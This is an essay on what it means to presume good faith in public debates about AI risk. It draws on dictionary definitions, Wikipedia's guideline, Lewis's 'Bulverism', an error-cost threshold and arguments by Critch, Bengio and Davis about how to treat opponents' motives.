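# Presuming good faith in debates about AI risk, and how critics and opponents are treated

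## What it means to presume good faith

Presuming good faith means treating a speaker as sincere until there is enough evidence otherwise. Lawyers, negotiators and Wikipedia's volunteer editors use some version of the idea. It matters in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because people often attribute an opponent's view to something other than the reasons the opponent gives. Opponents of regulation accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to win rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Some people who fear that AI could end humanity call Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed calls to slow AI down in 2026, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) wrote in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the three might have "self-serving reasons", but warned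 readers not to dismiss the danger.

The people in these debates fall into loose camps. Justen maps them in *A guide to the AI tribes*, and discloses that he works at a journalism centre that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that this calls for action. At the far end of that camp, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if researchers use anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Much of the camp's money comes from people and organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Scholars of ethics and bias, among them the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, study harms that AI already does, such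 as racial bias in facial recognition, and ask why speculative dangers get so much attention. Accelerationists want faster progress and little regulation. Investors and officials close to the Trump administration have adopted much of their outlook, though populists on the right such as Steve Bannon resist it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. Sceptics doubt that the danger is so severe. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI at all. People also change camps. In about 1998, Eliezer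 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the "Singularity", a runaway takeoff of machine intelligence, as fast as possible, and he is now among the best-known advocates of stopping AI development.

### Honesty, hidden motives and truth-seeking

In the classic cases of bad faith, people deliberately misrepresent what they believe or intend. Soldiers raise a white flag and then open fire when the enemy comes forward to take prisoners. Military lawyers call this perfidy, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits it. A company's representative enters negotiations with a union without intending to compromise. A prosecutor argues a position he knows is false. Bad faith is different from hostility, since a soldier in uniform who simply shoots is just as hostile but deceives nobody.

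On this reading, good faith means representing one's own beliefs and intentions honestly, and bad faith means deliberately misrepresenting them. Because bad faith must be deliberate, a person can be wrong, biased, careless or well paid for holding a view and still be arguing in good faith.

Many people who argue about AI use "good faith" to mean something more demanding. In one common usage, a speaker must have no hidden motive. The blogger Zack Davis, for example, calls it bad faith when someone's apparent reasons differ from their real ones. In another usage, found among some people interested in rationality and effective altruism, everyone in the conversation must mainly want to help each other and any onlookers reach true beliefs.

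Elon Musk's support for a pause in 2023 shows how far these usages can differ. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model of the time, for at least six months. Musk backed the pause while reportedly preparing to launch his own AI lab, and according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, some people suggested that he wanted time to catch up. That is unproven, but suppose he sincerely thought the technology dangerous and also saw an advantage for himself in the delay. If good faith means honesty, he argued in good faith, because he meant what he said about the danger. If it means having no hidden motive, he did not, because he kept back a reason that readers would have wanted to know. If it means truth-seeking, he would have failed even without the lab, as would a campaigner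 with no money at stake and nothing to hide, because people who sign a demand for a policy are mainly trying to bring it about.

A publicly known financial interest does not by itself show that someone is insincere. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) printed Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI could destroy humanity next to the $7.3 billion he had raised for Anthropic. The money may well have shaped his judgement, but it was not hidden, and an accuser would still need some reason to think that his stated estimate was not his real one. The essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) also treats interest and sincerity as separate questions. Despite that title, it describes the AI safety camp as serious people who "mean the words they use".

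The fullest argument that good faith means honesty comes from an Effective Altruism Forum contributor who writes as TFD. TFD considers what the phrase ordinarily means, not how people ought to behave, and starts with dictionaries. Merriam-Webster defines bad faith as a lack of honesty in dealing with other people, and its legal entry refers to intentional deception. The American Heritage entry for good faith likewise refers to a sincere intention to be honest. One example sentence fits this definition less well because it describes a tenant who accuses her landlord of bad faith after he promised to paint the apartment and never did. TFD answers that the broken promise gives her grounds to suspect deceit, and that people may make accusations they cannot yet prove.

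TFD then considers how people use the phrase. A "good-faith mistake" is an error made honestly. If unconscious bias were enough for bad faith, few mistakes would qualify, and the expression would lose most of its use. The last and best evidence comes from negotiation. People routinely bargain in good faith, even though each party wants a good deal for itself and nobody thinks they have met to discover the truth. Good faith must therefore be a limit on how people pursue their aims, whatever those aims are. TFD suggests that communities that prize truth-seeking may have mistaken this limit for a goal.

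The negotiation case seems decisive against the truth-seeking reading as an account of ordinary language. It also counts against the hidden-motive reading, since negotiators routinely conceal how little they would settle for and nobody thinks them dishonest for it. Usage varies somewhat, however, and some older definitions of bad faith include self-deception, which TFD's account leaves out. TFD also grants that honest representation is not a very high standard, and a debate in which everybody is honest can still be a bad debate. The practical reason to keep the narrow definition is that it makes the accusation specific. Accusing someone of bad faith then means accusing them of deceit, a serious charge that evidence can support or undermine. In the hidden-motive sense, the charge would be true of nearly everyone in the AI debate at some time, including most of the people who make it.

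### What a presumption adds

A presumption of good faith is an instruction about what to do while nobody knows whether good faith is present. The philosopher David Godden, in *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022), starts from a definition by the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, who held that people may keep supposing what is presumed until somebody gives a good enough reason to drop it. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) similarly describes legal presumptions as practical instructions for how a court should proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. The presumption of innocence is the best known. People also make presumptions in daily life. When a friend fails to turn up, they don't start by assuming that the friend stayed away on purpose to humiliate them.

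A listener who presumes good faith in an argument treats the speaker as sincere unless there is enough evidence to the contrary. Whoever alleges bad faith has to produce that evidence. The speaker does not have to prove sincerity first, which would be hard to do anyway. The listener can presume good faith while privately doubting the speaker, just as a juror may think a defendant is guilty and still have to acquit because the evidence is insufficient. A journalist who doubts an executive, for example, can still report the executive's reasons as the executive gave them.

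Godden and Douglas Walton argue in *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* that a presumption attaches to a claim and shifts the burden of proof at that point in the dialogue. Evidence that a company's spokesman lied about one matter therefore does not automatically settle whether he was sincere about another, although it would be odd if it had no bearing. Godden also discusses Fred Kauffeld's rival to Whately's view, which bases ordinary presumptions on suppositions about risk. Roughly, people expect honesty from one another because a speaker caught lying has something to lose. If Kauffeld is right, the presumption ought to be stronger where exposure is likely and damaging, and weaker where a speaker could mislead at no risk. Whately's formula doesn't address this or specify how much evidence is sufficient, and people who accept the presumption in principle can still disagree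 a good deal about when it lapses.

A forum post titled "The Good-Faith Actor Principle" uses a similar name for a different idea, that the most advanced AI systems need to be safe only when used by people who mean well. That proposal concerns who should have access to a technology, while the presumption of good faith concerns how people treat each other in public argument.

### Charity and Rapoport's rules

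People often confuse the presumption of good faith, which is about whether a speaker is sincere, with the principle of charity, which is about how to interpret what the speaker says. The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in the late 1950s, while asking how a listener works out whom a name refers to. He imagined a man called Charles who says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was too fond of a certain Latin construction, and was married to Boadicea. No one fits all five statements, but Julius Caesar fits more than anyone else, so the listener should conclude that Charles means him and is wrong about the marriage.

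W. V. O. Quine applied the principle to a harder case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he imagined a translator who faces a wholly unknown language and can rely only on the speaker's behaviour and surroundings. Quine advised that if the translation has the speaker asserting something startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. His student Donald Davidson generalised the idea and sometimes preferred the name "rational accommodation". Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* divides Davidson's version into two parts. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought, and assumes that the speaker is responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. In teaching and everyday debate, the principle has become the simpler advice to give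 a view provisional sympathy and understand it in its most persuasive form before evaluating it.

Charity and good faith can conflict. A listener who finds it incredible that anyone expects AI to kill everybody may charitably decide that Bensinger and colleagues are exaggerating for effect. Presuming good faith means accepting that they expect what they say they expect, and then arguing about whether they are right. A reader can also be charitable to a lobbyist's position, constructing the best possible case for it, while remaining quite sure that the lobbyist does not believe it.

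For critics who want a procedure, the philosopher Daniel Dennett passes on a set of rules from Anatol Rapoport, a social psychologist and game theorist. As Dennett, in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, gives them, a critic should take four steps in order:

1. Restate the target's position so clearly and fairly that the target wishes they had put it that way.
2. List the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared.
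3. Mention anything learned from the target.
4. Only then begin to rebut or criticise.

Dennett recommends the rules as a remedy for caricature and admits that he struggles to follow them. A critic can follow them without being gentle, and Dennett also tells critics to point out obvious contradictions forcefully. A critic also doesn't need to form an opinion about the target's honesty, although the first step works only if the target will acknowledge a fair restatement of their view.

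### Wikipedia's working rule

Wikipedia's guideline *Assume good faith* asks editors to assume that others are not deliberately trying to hurt the encyclopedia, even when their actions do hurt it. An editor who doubts someone's good faith should support the doubt with "diffs", the stored records of exactly what a person changed on a page. Editors can drop the assumption when there is obvious evidence against it, such as vandalism. Even when bad faith seems likely, they should usually discuss the conduct and not the motive, because talk of motives tends to spread resentment and unsupported accusations invite accusations in return. Sanctions for repeated violations apply whether or not the person meant well, so an administrator can deal with a persistent rule-breaker without first judging their motives.

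Under the guideline, presuming good faith is separate from both courtesy and trust. Editors are to stay civil even towards someone whose bad faith is already plain. When an editor uploads an image, others assume that the editor intended to comply with copyright law, but not that the editor has complied. The uploader must still supply the documentation, and others may delete the image if the documentation is inadequate. Similarly, a regulator can accept that a company's safety promises are sincere and still ask to inspect the work.

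Presuming good faith does not require agreement. Some of the more severe critics in the AI debate accept that their opponents are sincere but concede nothing else. An essay in Prospect borrows the label TESCREAL, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined to criticise a complex of ideas they consider deeply problematic, but treats both the "doomers" and the accelerationists as sincere believers. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes about the limits of responsible scepticism towards superintelligence and says it would be wrong to dismiss as charlatans those who expect it soon.

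Some Wikipedia editors found that people can misuse the rule of assuming good faith against others. Their unofficial essay, *Assume the assumption of good faith*, observes that a person who tells another to assume good faith is often assuming that the other has failed to. In one example, Bill thinks a featured article falls short of Wikipedia's standards and asks whether the process for choosing such articles has a problem. Steve tells him to assume good faith, since "no one is trying to sabotage the wiki". Bill had only suggested a lapse of judgement, but Steve responded as if he had alleged sabotage. In another example, Greg says it is discourteous of Randy to keep posting on the page of a user who has asked him to stop. Randy protests that this assumes bad faith, but the essay sides with Greg, who thinks that Randy means well and has judged badly. People can call someone mistaken, confused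 or rude without calling them dishonest, so a person who responds to such criticism by demanding good faith has changed the subject.

The rule does not apply unchanged to public debate. The essay defines bad faith as a deliberate attempt to be unconstructive, so a vandal who hides nothing still acts in bad faith. TFD defends a different sense of the term. Wikipedia also has a public record of every edit and administrators who can settle a dispute, while an argument about a company's reasons for supporting a bill usually has neither.

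### Politics as mistake and politics as conflict

People arguing about AI disagree about whether they share a project, as the editors of an encyclopedia do, and much of the disagreement about good faith comes from that. The best-known version of the underlying contrast is in the blogger Scott Alexander's 2018 post *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, which credits the idea to a commenter named no_bear_so_low. Alexander describes mistake theorists as treating politics like medicine, where the state is ill and everyone is a doctor with a different view of the diagnosis. Conflict theorists, in his description, treat politics as war between blocs with different interests and very unequal money and influence.

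A mistake theorist considers debate essential and thinks it hardly matters who paid for an argument, because the funding doesn't change whether the argument is sound. The mistake theorist appeals to the principle of charity and to Hanlon's razor, the maxim that one should not blame malice for what stupidity explains better. A conflict theorist thinks debate clarifies a little at best. An employee can "debate" a pay rise with the boss, but both know they are on opposite sides and that power will largely decide the matter. On this view, someone who insists on neutral discussion between the strong and the weak is helping the strong.

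Alexander leaned towards the mistake theorists, though less firmly than before. He admitted that he had treated conflict theory as a simple error, as if its adherents had missed an introductory philosophy class, and he allowed that both views could be partly true. He had imagined an expert, paid by the rich, whose slides persuade the public that helping the poor would set off a volcano. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), one reader pointed out that even in this caricature the people who believe the slides are mistaken, and that reason and debate could win them over. In a follow-up post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) carried, Alexander accepted as fair the objection that public choice theory, the economic study of government that he had associated with the mistake theorists, itself assumes conflict between special interests.

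The contrast is not the same as the difference between honest and dishonest speakers, though people often use it as if it were. Alexander allowed for "hard" conflict theorists, who see politics as a clash between worldviews that each make sense from the inside, and opponents in such a clash have no need to lie. An accelerationist who wants AI built quickly and a campaigner who wants it stopped may both state their aims honestly and still be opposed after every factual question is answered. Presuming good faith would then be correct, but it would do very little to end their disagreement.

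## The case for presuming good faith

People can defend presuming good faith without believing that most speakers in the AI debate are honest. They can argue that a speaker's motive does not settle whether a claim is true, that shunning an honest person is often a worse mistake than listening to a dishonest one, that suspicion provokes more suspicion, and that people may later need the opponents they are now tempted to dismiss. These arguments are largely independent, and some are stronger than others when deceivers are skilled or speakers are powerful.

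### Motives and truth

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that she can't get elected without it. Her critics would commit the fallacy if they concluded that her position is wrong. So would her admirers if the position had cost her campaign contributions and they concluded that she must be right. Similarly, giving up a well-paid job to warn about AI is good evidence that a researcher is sincere, but the warning could still be mistaken.

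The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes two common versions of the error. In one, people reject an industrialist's study of pollution from his own factories because the results suit him, although the study may be sound. In the other, people ignore a neighbour's advice to exercise because the neighbour never does. The charge that Anthropic is hypocritical for building what it warns about has the same weakness when people use it as a reason to doubt the warning.

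In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and going straight to explaining how they became so foolish. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man, and Bulver realises that he will never need to refute anybody. Lewis answered with the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to do the sum. The man's wishes may help to explain a mistake, but they are irrelevant if the sum comes out as he said. Lewis therefore had no objection to discussing motives, provided that the refutation came first.

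He also pointed out that everyone can play Bulver's game. In the AI debate, a critic can dismiss Amodei's warnings as advertising for a powerful product, but if Amodei had offered reassurances instead, the critic could have said he was protecting sales. An AI safety researcher's salary may depend on the danger being real, and an investor's returns may depend on governments believing that it isn't. Since an unflattering explanation is available for almost any position, true or false, finding one does little to show whether the position is true.

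The way a belief arose can be a good reason to accept it. Klement gives the example of someone with good eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight. It is much harder to argue that a belief is false because of how it arose, since the process behind it would have to be wrong more often than right. Wishful thinking isn't that unreliable. It is sometimes right, as a toy that answers questions at random would be, so a claim that rests on it is unsupported, but this doesn't show that the claim is false.

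That limit is important when an audience has only the speaker's word. If an executive says that an unreleased model passed its safety tests, outsiders cannot verify the claim, and the executive's stake in the answer is a good reason to wait for an independent check. That stake matters far less if the executive argues from published facts. The executive is no more likely to be sincere in that case, but sincerity is less important when listeners can check the argument themselves, so they risk little by presuming it.

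### The costs of the two errors

A listener who is unsure about a speaker can go wrong by shunning an honest person or by trusting a deceiver. Let S be the cost of shunning an honest person, D the cost of being deceived, and p the probability, in the listener's judgement, that the speaker is in bad faith. Shunning is an error only if the speaker is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × S. Trusting is an error only if the speaker is not, so its expected cost is p × D. The listener should shun the speaker only if trusting would cost more:

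p × D > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S/(S + D).

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 5 and D is 1. The threshold is then 5/6, or about 0.83. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker is lying should still hear them out, because the expected loss is 0.5 from trusting the speaker and 2.5 from shunning them. If S is 1 and D is 5, the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 0.17, and a 20% chance that the speaker is lying is enough reason to stop relying on them.

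Legal scholars have used the same reasoning for criminal trials. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains how Kaplan derived a standard of proof in 1967 by comparing how bad the two kinds of wrong verdict are. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio that goes back to the jurist William Blackstone, jurors should convict only when they are at least 91% sure.

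Whether to presume good faith depends on the setting. In a seminar on whether AI could escape human control, participants can examine every argument, so a speaker who privately disbelieves his own objection does little damage. Excluding an honest speaker could lose an objection that nobody else would have raised. But suppose a company assures legislators that it will test its models voluntarily, so no legal duty is necessary. If they believe an insincere assurance, the public may go unprotected for years, which is worse than subjecting an honest company to inspections it didn't need. A legislator can therefore reasonably presume an executive's good faith in a seminar but decline to rely on it when voting on a law.

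Presuming good faith makes sense only if a listener who knows nothing specific about a speaker should put the chance of insincerity below the threshold. A low threshold can therefore rule out the presumption. If more than one in six of the companies that offer such assurances were insincere, legislators using the second set of numbers should start from distrust.

Legislators usually have a third option, which is to check. Suppose inspectors would expose a false assurance quickly enough to cut D from 5 to 0.2, with S still at 1. The threshold then rises from 0.17 to 0.83. Inspection has costs, but it lets legislators presume good faith without risking much if they are wrong. Similarly, Wikipedia's editors can assume that an uploader meant to respect copyright because they also require the documents.

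Jellema describes two difficulties with Kaplan's formula that also apply to this one. First, the formula counts only errors, although correct decisions also have value. Scholars who kept Blackstone's ratio but assigned different plausible values to correct verdicts arrived at standards from 55% to 95%. The remedy is to define S as how much worse it is to shun an honest person than to hear them, and D as how much worse it is to trust a deceiver than to catch one. If exposing a fraud would do a lot of good, D is larger and the threshold lower. Second, a threshold doesn't determine how many errors of each kind people will make. That also depends on how many speakers are deceivers and how good the evidence is, so a community with a very demanding standard could still shun many honest people.

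In a real dispute all the numbers are guesses, and there are reasons to think people err toward suspicion. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who are neither ignorant nor incompetent continually suppress facts and misrepresent their opponents "in perfect good faith". If he was right, conduct that looks like deliberate deceit is often sincere, and a listener who takes each distortion as proof of lying will set p too high. Listeners are also likely to set S too low, because most of that cost falls on the speaker, who goes unheard, and on the rest of the audience, who miss the argument. Mill thought that abuse from those who hold the prevailing opinion also deters others from expressing dissenting views or listening to them.

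### Suspicion answered with suspicion

The arguments so far assume that the listener's behaviour doesn't affect the speaker's honesty. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, considers how an accusation changes the behaviour of the people who hear it. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a March 2026 post, he argues that some people who try to raise awareness of AI risk are making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging the parties to see one another as enemies.

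He distinguishes enmity from conflict. Parties in a conflict may be working hard on a solution that suits both, whereas enemies generally don't look for one. He defines promoting enmity as drawing attention to it in ways that make it more likely, which a person can do without saying anything false. In his example, a woman called Alice is asked about the leaders of two hostile groups. She promotes no enmity if she answers a private question with "I'm not sure". She promotes it minimally if she tells an unconnected colleague that the leaders basically hate each other, and a little more if she tells colleagues who are connected to the groups. In the most extreme case, she announces in a prominent social media post, addressed to one leader, that the other hates him and wants to destroy him.

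The harm comes through what Critch calls a "bad vibe", which he defines as a raised estimate of the chance that other parties are acting in bad faith. He uses "bad faith" more broadly than deceit, to mean that someone is not open to peaceful coexistence or mutually beneficial relations, so a declared enemy would qualify. In his extreme case, Alice becomes convinced that Bob wants the exact opposite of whatever she wants. She then has no reason to look for an agreement, because she believes none could leave them both better off. If she is wrong, they will miss every bargain that was open to them.

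Milder suspicions can have the same effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice would gain 3 points from a deal if Bob kept it and lose 2 if he exploited it. She should try for the deal as long as she thinks the chance of exploitation is below 60%. If a public accusation raises her estimate from 50% to 70%, she will walk away, though Bob has done nothing. Bob sees only that she left, so he has more reason to think she never wanted an agreement. Two AI companies or governments that might have agreed to slow down together could lose the chance in this way.

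Critch's main public example is a tweet in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubts this, but he was more struck that none of the prominent replies asked whether it was wise to promote enmity between military leaders and AI developers. One reader thought Critch had misread the tweet, and that Yudkowsky was warning political leaders in general about people who already saw those leaders as opponents.

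The evidence for Critch's argument is thin. Many of his observations come from private or semi-private conversations with activists, and he says he is only describing a causal pathway, whose harm may or may not outweigh the benefits of open discussion. Experiments on how opponents judge each other's motives test the mechanism better. But his argument is plausible as a claim about incentives, and it applies most strongly where the parties will have to trust each other's promises.

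Several readers objected to Critch's advice about what to say in public. One argued that the relationship between Altman and Amodei has gone well beyond ordinary competition. People write plans for governing AI that assume the two can cooperate, and those plans will rest on a mistake if everyone who knows better stays quiet out of tact. This is a serious objection to Critch's advice, but a weaker one to presuming good faith, because someone who reports that two executives can't stand each other isn't accusing either of lying.

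Another reader argued that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies", with whom no compromise is possible. Others replied that countries at war still sign treaties, and that a campaigner can condemn what someone is doing without calling them an evil person. The second reply seems right, since a person can want the law to stop an AI company tomorrow and still accept that its founders believe what they say. But presuming good faith cannot make compromise possible when one side regards any version of the project as unacceptable.

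### Opponents as allies and as sources of correction

Opponents on one question often agree on another. In 2025 the AI Futures Project's forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual change. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project described the biggest disagreement as "paradigmatic" and, in the same passage, thanked Narayanan and Kapoor for the effort they had put into debating it. That July, people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near term at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none.

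The resulting joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven points of agreement. Its authors still disagreed "wildly" about the distant future, but they all thought that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values, was unsolved, and that AI systems of the time should not control critical systems autonomously. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test the models, and governments to strengthen whistleblower protections. They also began working together on measurements to help show which side was right.

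The two teams would probably not have produced this essay if they had spent the previous year attributing each other's views to money or ideology. But these researchers enjoyed debate and had little to gain from deceiving each other, and one friendly case cannot show that presuming good faith caused the cooperation. Some people in industry have also tried to engage with their critics. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by their company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) begin by noting that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They say they want to engage with these critics, but complain that no single text sets out the case they have to answer.

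A longer example of answering opponents' reasons is Yoshua Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), in which he replies to people who see no need to worry about catastrophe. Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, was then chairing an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. He mentions his many debates with "my friend Yann LeCun", a fellow AI pioneer with very different views. He gives separate answers to people who think that human-level AI is centuries away, that superhuman AI will be kind, that treaties cannot work, or that freely sharing the most advanced models will keep everyone safe.

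Bengio agrees with his opponents where he thinks they have a point. He accepts that the dialogue systems of that time reasoned and planned less well than people, and that openly sharing models might then have been doing more good than harm. He grants those who want faster progress that the benefits could be enormous, but answers that it would be better to cure cancer a little later than to risk everyone's lives or freedom. Some critics compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of hell justifies believing in God. Bengio replies that the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey put the chance of AI causing extinction-level harm at 5%, which is not minute. Readers can dispute any of these answers without first having to defend their own character.

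Bengio does bring up motives. After answering the case for acceleration, he adds that it often comes from very rich individuals and corporate lobbies with "a vested financial interest" in short-term profit. Later he writes that people who oppose regulation often have "a financial or personal interest" in speeding up the race. The first remark follows Lewis's order, because Bengio answers the argument before explaining why people make it. He makes the second while urging people worried about present harms to unite with people worried about future ones, and he names no opponents and offers no evidence about any in particular. An academic who opposes regulation and has no stake in any company could fairly resent that remark.

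Bengio says companies can rationally ignore the risk because everyone else bears most of the harm, and he thinks developers can easily convince themselves that they will find a solution in time. Neither remark accuses anyone of deceit, since people in either position may be sincere. His essay is therefore a good example of how to answer an opponent's reasons, though he does not always keep to them.

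His appeal for unity also shows why the argument from future allies matters. People had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it drew attention away from existing human rights violations. He disagreed but treated them as natural partners, since both groups want public oversight of AI. If he had dismissed them as insincere, he would have lost that partnership along with the argument. Opponents who never become partners are still useful because they have the strongest incentive to look for mistakes.

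### The objection that it rewards skilled deceivers

People lose the presumption of good faith when there is evidence that they lied. Skilled liars leave less of it than clumsy ones, often none, so the rule seems to favour the people it ought to catch. If deceivers notice that a community trusts by default, more of them may come.

The point about motives and truth still holds despite this objection when listeners can check what the speaker says, because even a skilled liar cannot make an invalid argument valid. If they have to take the speaker's word, as with the results of a company's private safety tests, the point never gave them a reason to believe the speaker, and a skilled liar makes independent checking more necessary.

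The error-cost rule also still holds, but it may no longer support presuming good faith. If skilled deceivers are common, p is higher for every speaker, including those with clean records, and if they do great damage, the threshold is lower. A community that follows the rule has to revise its starting estimate of p as it learns how often it was fooled.

Critch's argument fares worse because enmity is often one-sided, as a reader who replied to his post pointed out. If A already treats B as an enemy, B may lose more by continuing to trust A than by recognising the danger. Accusing a skilled deceiver still does the harm that Critch describes, but the bargain it rules out may have been a trap. The obvious fix is to presume good faith at first and stop after a betrayal, as in some strategies for repeated games. The hope of a future alliance is also a weak reason to presume good faith in a skilled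 deceiver, since the alliance may be a trap too. The hope of correction is not weakened in this way, because an insincere critic can still find a real hole in a safety plan.

### The objection that it protects the powerful

AI companies have lobbyists, easy access to officials and most of the evidence about their own conduct. If an accuser must prove bad faith, and the company holds the proof, the presumption of good faith can look like a rule that only outsiders have to follow.

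Mill gives the best reply. He argued in *On Liberty* that the worst offence in controversy is to stigmatise one's opponents as bad and immoral people. He thought this does most harm to those with unpopular opinions, because they are few and uninfluential and hardly anyone else cares whether they are treated justly. Nor can they safely do the same to their opponents, since abusing those who hold the prevailing opinion only hurts their own cause. On this view, a norm against impugning motives protects the weak more than the strong. But Mill also conceded much of the objection. He noticed that people who call for temperate discussion usually want to restrain attacks on the prevailing opinion and leave its defenders free to be as rude as they like. A presumption of good faith that officials extend to companies but not to activists would fully deserve the criticism.

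Mill was writing about opinion, and in the AI debate the popular side and the powerful side are not always the same. A company can be widely disliked and still get the law it wants. Who counts as the outsider also depends on the group. An investor and a campaigner for a pause may each be the outsider in the other's circle.

The error-cost rule deals with this objection better than the other arguments do, because it doesn't require the same presumption for everyone. A large company that loses one committee's trust has many other ways to be heard, so S is small, and a false assurance from it could harm millions of people, so D is large. For an unknown critic, one public accusation of bad faith may stop people from listening at all, while wrongly believing the critic for a time usually does little harm. With the illustrative numbers, the threshold would be around 0.17 for the company and 0.83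 for the critic.

The point about motives and truth also holds here, because a company's power and wealth do not determine whether its arguments are true. The argument from suspicion is weaker, because avoiding enmity preserves a bargain only if the stronger side was willing to bargain. One reader who replied to Critch's post argued that hostility can give a neglected party leverage, because an opponent who used to ignore it now has a reason to negotiate. The argument from future allies is stronger, because campaigners who want safer AI will probably need the cooperation of engineers and executives inside the companies. One of Critch's readers warned that researchers who are called evil become less willing to listen. Another argued that persuasion will never be enough, because someone will always take the job of a researcher who quits, so the researchers have to be stopped. Even if campaigners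 tried to stop them by law, they would still want insiders to testify about what the companies are doing.

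## The case for arguing only about the claims

A listener who presumes good faith still takes a position on the speaker, even if only a provisional one. In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack Davis argues that people should instead mostly answer what others say and treat why they say it as off-topic. He doesn't advise accusing people of bad faith, despite the title. He tries to avoid the terms "good faith" and "bad faith" because he suspects that most people who use them don't know what they mean, and that the distinction may not be useful.

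### Why hidden motives might be normal

Davis counts any gap between a person's apparent reasons and their real ones as bad faith, and he thinks such gaps are everywhere. He argues that evolution shaped people to believe whatever it benefited their ancestors to believe. In a social species that isn't always the truth, because someone can gain more by getting others to accept a convenient picture of the world than by having an accurate one. People also lie most persuasively when they believe their own lies. By default, when people want others to do something, they explain why it is in the others' interest, and they don't admit to doing so.

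If Davis is right, the usual response to bad faith makes little sense. People treat the accusation as grave and think anyone guilty should be shut out of the conversation. That policy would make sense if hidden motives were rare, but if everyone has them, a community that applied it consistently would have to exclude all its members.

He also points to how quickly sincere people agree. Suppose one friend remembers that a concert is on Thursday, and the other has just checked the website and says it is on Friday. The first friend changes their mind at once. If two equally good students get different answers to a physics problem, each immediately becomes less confident, because either could have made the mistake. But most disagreements that people care about drag on, and people defend an answer because it is theirs. Davis infers that most such disagreements involve something besides a wish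 to get the right answer.

Davis answers the obvious objection, that people can be biased without deceiving anyone, by arguing that the difference rarely matters to a listener who only wants the facts. If someone says that a green apple is red, they may be lying or wearing rose-coloured glasses, but either way the report doesn't depend on the apple's colour, and a listener who believes it ends up wrong. He thinks the main difference is that a liar resists correction more. A biased person will often give way to a good enough argument, while a liar keeps lying until somebody catches them in front of an audience with power over them.

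The difference between bias and lying matters more in the AI debate than Davis suggests. Suppose an executive tells a reporter that her company's new model is safe and that an outside laboratory tested it in March. If she is merely biased, the reporter should discount her opinion about safety but can probably believe her about the test, since biased people rarely make up an event like that. If she is a liar, he can't rely on either statement. Arguing with her for another hour is also more likely to be worthwhile if she is only biased.

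### Keeping to the claims or naming a motive

Davis mainly recommends sticking to what he calls the object level, which means judging arguments on their merits even if the speaker probably has an ulterior motive. He thinks this brings most of the benefits of presuming good faith without requiring anyone to assume the speaker is honest. For example, an AI safety researcher may privately believe that an investor opposes regulation for the money. She can still answer his argument about the cost of compliance without pretending to trust him or gathering evidence against him.

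The alternative is "full-contact psychoanalysis", in which people debate the claims and also freely question each other's motives. Davis thinks this is hard to do well and that most people should usually avoid it. He would keep it as a last resort against stonewalling. If a critic points out a contradiction and the other person changes the subject, the critic can first reply that the new subject doesn't resolve the contradiction. If that fails, the critic can suggest that the other person is trying not to be pinned down. The other person then has to address the contradiction or give another reason for changing the subject.

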